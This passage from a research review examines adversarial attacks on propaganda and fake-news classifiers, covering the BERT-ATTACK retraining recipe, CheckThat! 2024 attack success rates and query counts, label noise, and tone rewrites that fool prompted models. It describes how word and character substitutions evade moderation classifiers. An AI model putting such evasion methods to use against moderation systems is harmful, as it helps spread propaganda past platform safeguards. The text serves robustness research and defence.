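2. Run BERT-ATTACK on every one of those sentences, swapping words to try to change the classifier's answer.
3. Keep the altered sentences that succeeded, and give each one the label of its original.
4. Train the classifier once more on the original and altered sentences together.

Suppose that changing "Despite" to "Given" made the classifier switch from a correct "propaganda" to "not propaganda". In the fourth step, the classifier receives both versions with the label 1 (propaganda), and training adjusts its parameters to raise the altered version's score. Ideally, it learns to give "despite" less weight in every sentence. But it could also memorise this pair, or learn to resist only the kinds of swap that BERT-ATTACK tends to find.

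### The CheckThat! 2024 results on propaganda

Each cell below gives the share of answers changed, the semantic score and the BODEGA score on the 416 propaganda sentences. The last two rows show older attacks that the organisers ran for comparison.

| Attack | What it changes | BiLSTM | BERT | Adversarially trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | words | 94% / 0.77 / 0.65 | 97% / 0.77 / 0.68 | 93% / 0.75 / 0.62 |
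| TextTrojaners | words | 97% / 0.80 / 0.70 | 99% / 0.71 / 0.62 | 97% / 0.55 / 0.45 |
| Palöri | words | 98% / 0.68 / 0.60 | 97% / 0.64 / 0.56 | 54% / 0.55 / 0.25 |
| MMU_NLP | words or characters | 57% / 0.74 / 0.40 | 47% / 0.75 / 0.33 | 40% / 0.76 / 0.28 |
| SINAI | characters | 37% / 0.93 / 0.34 | 43% / 0.92 / 0.38 | 31% / 0.89 / 0.26 |
| TurQUaz | characters | 95% / 0.76 / 0.68 | 68% / 0.72 / 0.46 | 26% / 0.78 / 0.20 |
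| BERT-ATTACK | words | 80% / 0.72 / 0.53 | 70% / 0.68 / 0.43 | 32% / 0.69 / 0.20 |
| DeepWordBug | characters | 38% / 0.79 / 0.29 | 36% / 0.79 / 0.28 | 17% / 0.81 / 0.13 |

BERT-ATTACK changed 70% of BERT's answers but only 32% of those from the RoBERTa trained on altered text. This comparison favours the defence most, because the organisers had used the same attack to produce the extra training sentences. Like BERT-ATTACK, Palöri's method ranks words by importance and takes substitutes from a language model. Its success rate also fell, from 97% to 54%.

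The two leading entries lost little. OpenFact fell from 97% to 93%, with nearly the same semantic score. Its attack on propaganda could insert and merge words as well as replace them, so it could produce sentences unlike those in the extra training data. TextTrojaners fell only from 99% to 97%, but it had to rewrite much more heavily. Its semantic score fell from 0.71 to 0.55, and its character similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.79, which means about 24 changed characters in a sentence of average length instead of 16.

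TextTrojaners also needed more queries, averaging 10,287 per sentence compared with 4,097 for BERT. At a hundred queries a day, the most that the TREPAT researchers thought a social media user could make, that would take 103 days instead of 41. The delay is a real benefit where a platform limits the number of attempts. OpenFact didn't supply query counts, so we don't know how many its 93% required.

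Przybyła and colleagues conclude that the trained classifier was only slightly harder to attack and that attackers eventually succeeded in nearly all cases. That is fair for an attacker who can search indefinitely. But "slightly" understates the improvement on propaganda against TurQUaz, BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug, because the share of answers each attack changed fell by more than half.

### How much of the gain came from the training?

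Comparing BERT with RoBERTa can't show whether training on altered text makes classifiers robust, because the two classifiers differ in their base model as well as their training. RoBERTa also splits words into pieces differently, which could matter for misspellings. DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, changed 36% of BERT's answers and 17% of RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's extra training used text from an attack that swaps words, so much of this difference may come from the base model.

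Results on the competition's other four tasks are less encouraging. The organisers used the same method for each, but with fewer altered texts for partisan news.

| Task | BERT's answers changed by BERT-ATTACK | Trained RoBERTa's answers changed by BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 70% | 32% |
| Partisan news | 96% | 67% |
| COVID-19 misinformation | 74% | 68% |
| Rumours | 44% | 41% |
| Fact-checking | 77% | 79% |

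On fact-checking, the classifier became no more robust, even against the attack it had trained on. Switching to RoBERTa and adding adversarial training therefore doesn't reliably produce a robust classifier, and something about the propaganda task must have made it work better there. The comparison also lacks a control, a RoBERTa given the same amount of training on unaltered sentences only. Adversarial training would account for eight of the 38 points if BERT-ATTACK changed 40% of that model's answers, and for 33 if it changed 65%.

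### What people made of the rewrites

The organisers and teams also judged by hand whether altered texts had kept their meaning. They checked 100 successful attacks per team on the trained RoBERTa, using fact-checking texts, not propaganda. Two people judged each pair of texts, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic scores in the table come from the same task and classifier.

| Entry | Meaning kept, according to people | Automatic semantic score |
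|---|---|---|
| SINAI | 99% | 0.89 |
| MMU_NLP | 96% | 0.78 |
| TurQUaz | 62% | 0.75 |
| Palöri | 14% | 0.68 |
| OpenFact | 11% | 0.82 |
| TextTrojaners | 7% | 0.84 |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners, which led the automatic ranking, kept the meaning in only 11% and 7% of cases. Both had higher semantic scores than MMU_NLP, whose rewrites people accepted 96% of the time. A high semantic score evidently doesn't guarantee that a reader will find the same claim in the rewritten text.

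The percentages may be too harsh for propaganda, because changing 1990 to 1991 can make a true statement false but doesn't remove a false dilemma. However, TextTrojaners rewrote the propaganda sentences more heavily than the fact-checking texts (semantic scores of 0.55 and 0.84, respectively). So OpenFact's 93% and TextTrojaners's 97% are upper limits on the share of sentences where an attack caused an error.

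### When the old label is wrong

The third step of the recipe assumes that every edit is label-preserving. An attack has no way of checking this. Consider a sentence in which loaded language is the only technique:

| Sentence | Label in the training data | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The council rammed through its disgraceful parking charge. | 1 | 1 |
| The council approved its parking charge. (altered version) | 1 | 0 |
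| The council approved its library budget. | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the altered sentence is no longer propaganda, and the classifier correctly gives it a low probability of propaganda, p = 0.05. This still counts as a successful attack, so the sentence is added to the training data with the label 1 (propaganda). The usual training penalty is −ln(p) for label 1 and −ln(1 − p) for label 0, so the penalty is 3.00 instead of the 0.05 it would have been with the correct label.

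With this penalty, training pushes the log-odds by an amount proportional to the label minus p. When p is 0.05, a wrong label of 1 pushes them up with a strength of 0.95, while the correct label of 0 would push them down with a strength of 0.05. The mislabelled sentence therefore pushes 19 times as hard as a correctly labelled copy would.

The second and third sentences have opposite labels in the data and differ only in subject, so the classifier has to use that difference to separate them. If this happens often enough with sentences about parking, the classifier may learn that parking charges are a sign of propaganda. Training meant to stop it from relying on words could therefore teach it to rely on topics, which are less reliable.

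Attacks on neutral sentences cause the opposite problem. If BERT-ATTACK changes "criticised" to "savaged" and the sentence keeps the label 0, the classifier learns that "savaged" does not indicate propaganda. Both kinds of mistake teach it to give emotive words less weight, although such words are valid evidence for about half of the marked spans.

By a rough calculation, the first kind might make up a tenth of all the sentences labelled as propaganda in the enlarged training set. If 29% of the 12,675 original training sentences are positive, that is about 3,700 sentences. If the attack succeeds on 70% of those, and a quarter of the successful edits remove the only technique, the extra data contain about 650 sentences wrongly labelled as propaganda. The quarter is an assumption, because nobody has relabelled the sentences.

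*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, is at least as large as the mismatch between the distribution of the assigned labels and that of the true ones. Altering texts without changing their labels creates noise if, and only if, the alterations shift the true labels. For propaganda, replacing emotive words is therefore the riskiest kind of alteration.

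A low attack success rate doesn't show whether training has damaged a classifier. A classifier that had learned to ignore "disgraceful" would keep its answer when an attack removed the word, and would count as robust. This could explain part of the fall in the success rate from 70% to 32%.

### Training on both kinds of edit

Training against synonym swaps can make a model miss real changes in meaning. Chen and colleagues found this when BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another, but their full results show that the effect depends on the training method. SAFER swaps in synonyms at random during training, without checking whether the model's answer changes. A2T uses an attack to find the swaps, so it is closer to the CheckThat! recipe. Lower figures are better in both columns.

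| Training method for BERT | Synonym attack wrongly changes the answer | Antonym attack wrongly leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| A2T | 22% | 57% |
| SAFER | 11% | 63% |
| Balanced | 27% | 35% |

A2T made the model more resistant to synonyms without making it miss more changes. SAFER gave more protection but did increase missed changes, especially for RoBERTa, whose antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%. The CheckThat! method may therefore have done less harm than the parking example suggests. But these results may not carry over to propaganda detection, because a synonym seldom affects whether one sentence follows from another but can easily remove loaded language.

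The balanced method in the last row trains on both kinds of edit. For each sentence x, it makes a version x_s with synonyms, which should keep the label, and a version x_a with an antonym, which should change it. It then adds a term to the training penalty:

α · d(x, x_s) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_a))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and α and β set the weight of each part. The first part pulls the synonym version towards the original, and the second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least m from the original. Accuracy on unaltered sentences stayed at about 84%. A second version of the method with a different formula gave similar results.

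The marked spans in the SemEval corpus would allow something similar for propaganda. An edit outside the marked words could serve as x_s, and one that removes a sentence's only marked technique as x_a. The labels would still need checking, because the annotators missed some techniques and a word outside the span can be essential to an argument.

### Taking the tone out of fake news

A neutral rewrite is much less likely to make a training label wrong when the label is about truth. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite news articles in a neutral tone, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rewrites with the original labels. Their system, AdSent, also neutralises each new article before classifying it. An expert compared ten neutral rewrites with their originals and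 found no changed facts, so the original "real" and "fake" labels should still have applied.

On 90 neutralised political articles, AdSent classified 79 correctly and SheepDog, an earlier detector trained on articles in altered styles, classified 75 correctly. The gap was far wider on 1,584 neutralised articles about celebrities, where AdSent had a macro-F1 of 0.783 and SheepDog 0.396. SheepDog labelled 93% of the genuine articles fake. Training against one kind of rewriting had done little to make it robust to another, although AdSent also had the advantage of a much larger model.

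The same system would be a poor propaganda classifier, because neutralising every text before classification would delete most loaded language and name calling. Neutralising might help to find the other techniques, such as false dilemma, but Tahmasebi and colleagues tested the system only on real and fake news.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, studied how readily misinformation detectors learn shortcuts and tried to remove the shortcuts by rewriting the text. They first used a language model to plant a shortcut. For example, false items might be negative in tone and true ones positive in the training data, with the tones swapped in the test data. A detector that judged whether items were true would do equally well on both. The table gives BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets, which was 78.1% before the researchers planted any shortcuts.

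| Planted shortcut | No remedy | All texts paraphrased | All texts summarised | All texts neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |

BERT's accuracy of 9.1% means it had learned the sentiment so thoroughly that reversing all its answers would have made it right 91% of the time. The remedies rewrite the training and test texts in the same way, which weakens the planted difference in both. They helped a great deal, but the best one for sentiment still left BERT at 40%. Wan and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 341%, which is true but makes the detector sound better than it is, since it is still wrong more often than right.

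Rewriting also lowered BERT's accuracy by about two points in one test. The researchers had tried to plant signs of the author's age, but the language model mostly failed to convey them, and accuracy stayed at 73.4% until the researchers applied the remedies.

None of the 16 datasets has labels for propaganda techniques, and the planted shortcuts were unusually strong, so the scores of 7% to 9% don't measure how much ordinary propaganda classifiers depend on tone. They do show that BERT will use tone instead of content if tone predicts the training labels well enough. For propaganda labels, though, sentiment is partly legitimate evidence.

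### Paraphrases as extra training data

Paraphrases can also enlarge a training set when they aren't designed to attack a classifier. Fernández, Ojeda and colleagues (2024) used them this way in *VICTOR VECTORS @ DIPROMATS 2024*, for a competition on propaganda in diplomats' tweets. They gave GPT-3.5 the name and definition of a technique along with an example, and told it to keep the technique in its paraphrase. This instruction suits propaganda better than one to keep the meaning, but it doesn't guarantee that the paraphrase will do so.

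Their system took first place on the yes-or-no question in English, but the margin was tiny. With paraphrases, its F1 for the propaganda class was 0.691. Two versions that used machine-translated tweets instead of paraphrases scored 0.689 and 0.687. For three broad categories of propaganda, translation did better, with a macro-F1 of 0.628 against 0.604 for paraphrases.

The paraphrases can't have had much influence. The researchers added them for only two rare techniques, appeal to fear and appeal to popularity, making about sixty new tweets alongside some 8,400 originals. The version with paraphrases also derived its yes-or-no answers from its predictions of individual techniques, which could equally explain its small lead. All the English versions used some kind of extra data, so the official results don't show what the system would have scored without any.

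Fernández and colleagues tested their classifiers only on unaltered tweets. A classifier trained on several wordings of the same appeal to fear might well be better at recognizing a new wording, but nobody tested whether theirs were.

### Reasoning before labelling

A classifier that has to explain which technique a passage uses might depend less on single words. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) describes ReCoT, a system built on this idea. A language model writes out its reasoning about an article and then marks the propaganda spans. ReCoT compares those spans with the human annotations and has the model try again, using reasoning from other articles as examples. It keeps a new attempt only if the spans match the annotations better. After 25 rounds, ReCoT puts a few of the examples it kept into the prompt for new articles,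 and the model's parameters stay unchanged throughout.

The model's reasoning became more convincing. Experts rated its understanding of the intended technique as good in none of the cases at the start and in 83% at the end. Detection improved less consistently. The scores in the table range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the marked spans overlap with the annotators' spans, averaged over techniques.

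| Method | Indian news | SemEval news |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted without examples | 0.263 | 0.187 |
| Mistral, prompted with one example | 0.318 | 0.200 |
| ReCoT, best result | 0.364 | 0.200 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.412 | 0.235 |

On the SemEval articles, prompting with reasoning worked no better than a prompt with a single example. Afroz and colleagues suggest that their examples helped more on the Indian articles because those articles cover only two political events, so the reasoning in the prompt usually fits the article being classified. If so, ReCoT also depends somewhat on topic.

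Some of ReCoT's errors look like those of a vocabulary detector. It flagged a factual passage that contained the words "unlawful" and "not legally correct", and it missed the ridicule in "This is just a lollipop and a show-off". The researchers picked these cases to illustrate types of error, so the cases don't show how often each type occurs. But a model that writes out its reasons can still flag a passage because of a strong word and then name a technique to justify the flag.

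Kmainasi and colleagues had GPT-5 write explanations based on the correct annotations, then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate them. The model's macro-F1 on the yes-or-no question, averaged over English and Arabic, rose from 0.561 to 0.697. Fine-tuning the same model directly on the labels, techniques and spans gave 0.749.

More detailed labels may help a classifier perform better on other text. When the same researchers enlarged their English training set but used only yes-or-no labels, the score on their new test set rose from 0.582 to 0.711, while the score on an older test set fell from 0.641 to 0.593. When they also added techniques, spans and Arabic data, the scores were 0.735 and 0.685, though the Arabic data could account for part of this gain. Neither study tested altered sentences, so whether reasoning or detailed labels protect against rewriting remains unknown from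 this work.

### Prompted models without special training

A prompted model hasn't learned the quirks of one training corpus, so it may resist some attacks without adversarial training. In *Truth over Tricks*, the accuracy of a prompted Llama 3 fell only from 58.8% to 52.6% when the researchers planted a sentiment shortcut. But this was an easy test for Llama 3, because the shortcut was in training data it never used and its accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

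Tests that change the tone of the articles themselves give less encouraging results. Tahmasebi and colleagues found that a prompted Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified 267 fake celebrity stories in their original wording. It labelled 128 of these as real after a neutral rewrite, but only 26 after a positive rewrite and 34 after a negative one. The neutral tone seems to have made the model more likely to label a fake story as real.

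Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three prompted models with seven or eight billion parameters on similar articles. Sensational and emotional rewrites reduced accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level, while neutral ones did little damage. Both studies fit a model that associates emotion with falsehood, although their results appear to conflict. A neutral tone leads such a model to miss more fake stories but also to accept more genuine ones, so overall accuracy can hide the association.

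When the three researchers rewrote genuine news in the style of tabloids and fake news in the style of respected newspapers, the models' accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, but their confidence stayed about the same. A moderator who sent only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of the errors. The researchers caution that emotional rewrites might disrupt these models on any task, a possibility they didn't test.

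Some of this sensitivity to tone would be correct in a propaganda detector, so these error rates can't be applied to one. No published study seems to have tested a current prompted model on hand-labelled propaganda using either a guided attack or a neutral rewrite with relabelled sentences. The *ProBel* scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from unaltered sentences, so they don't show how either model would answer if "rammed through" were replaced with "approved".
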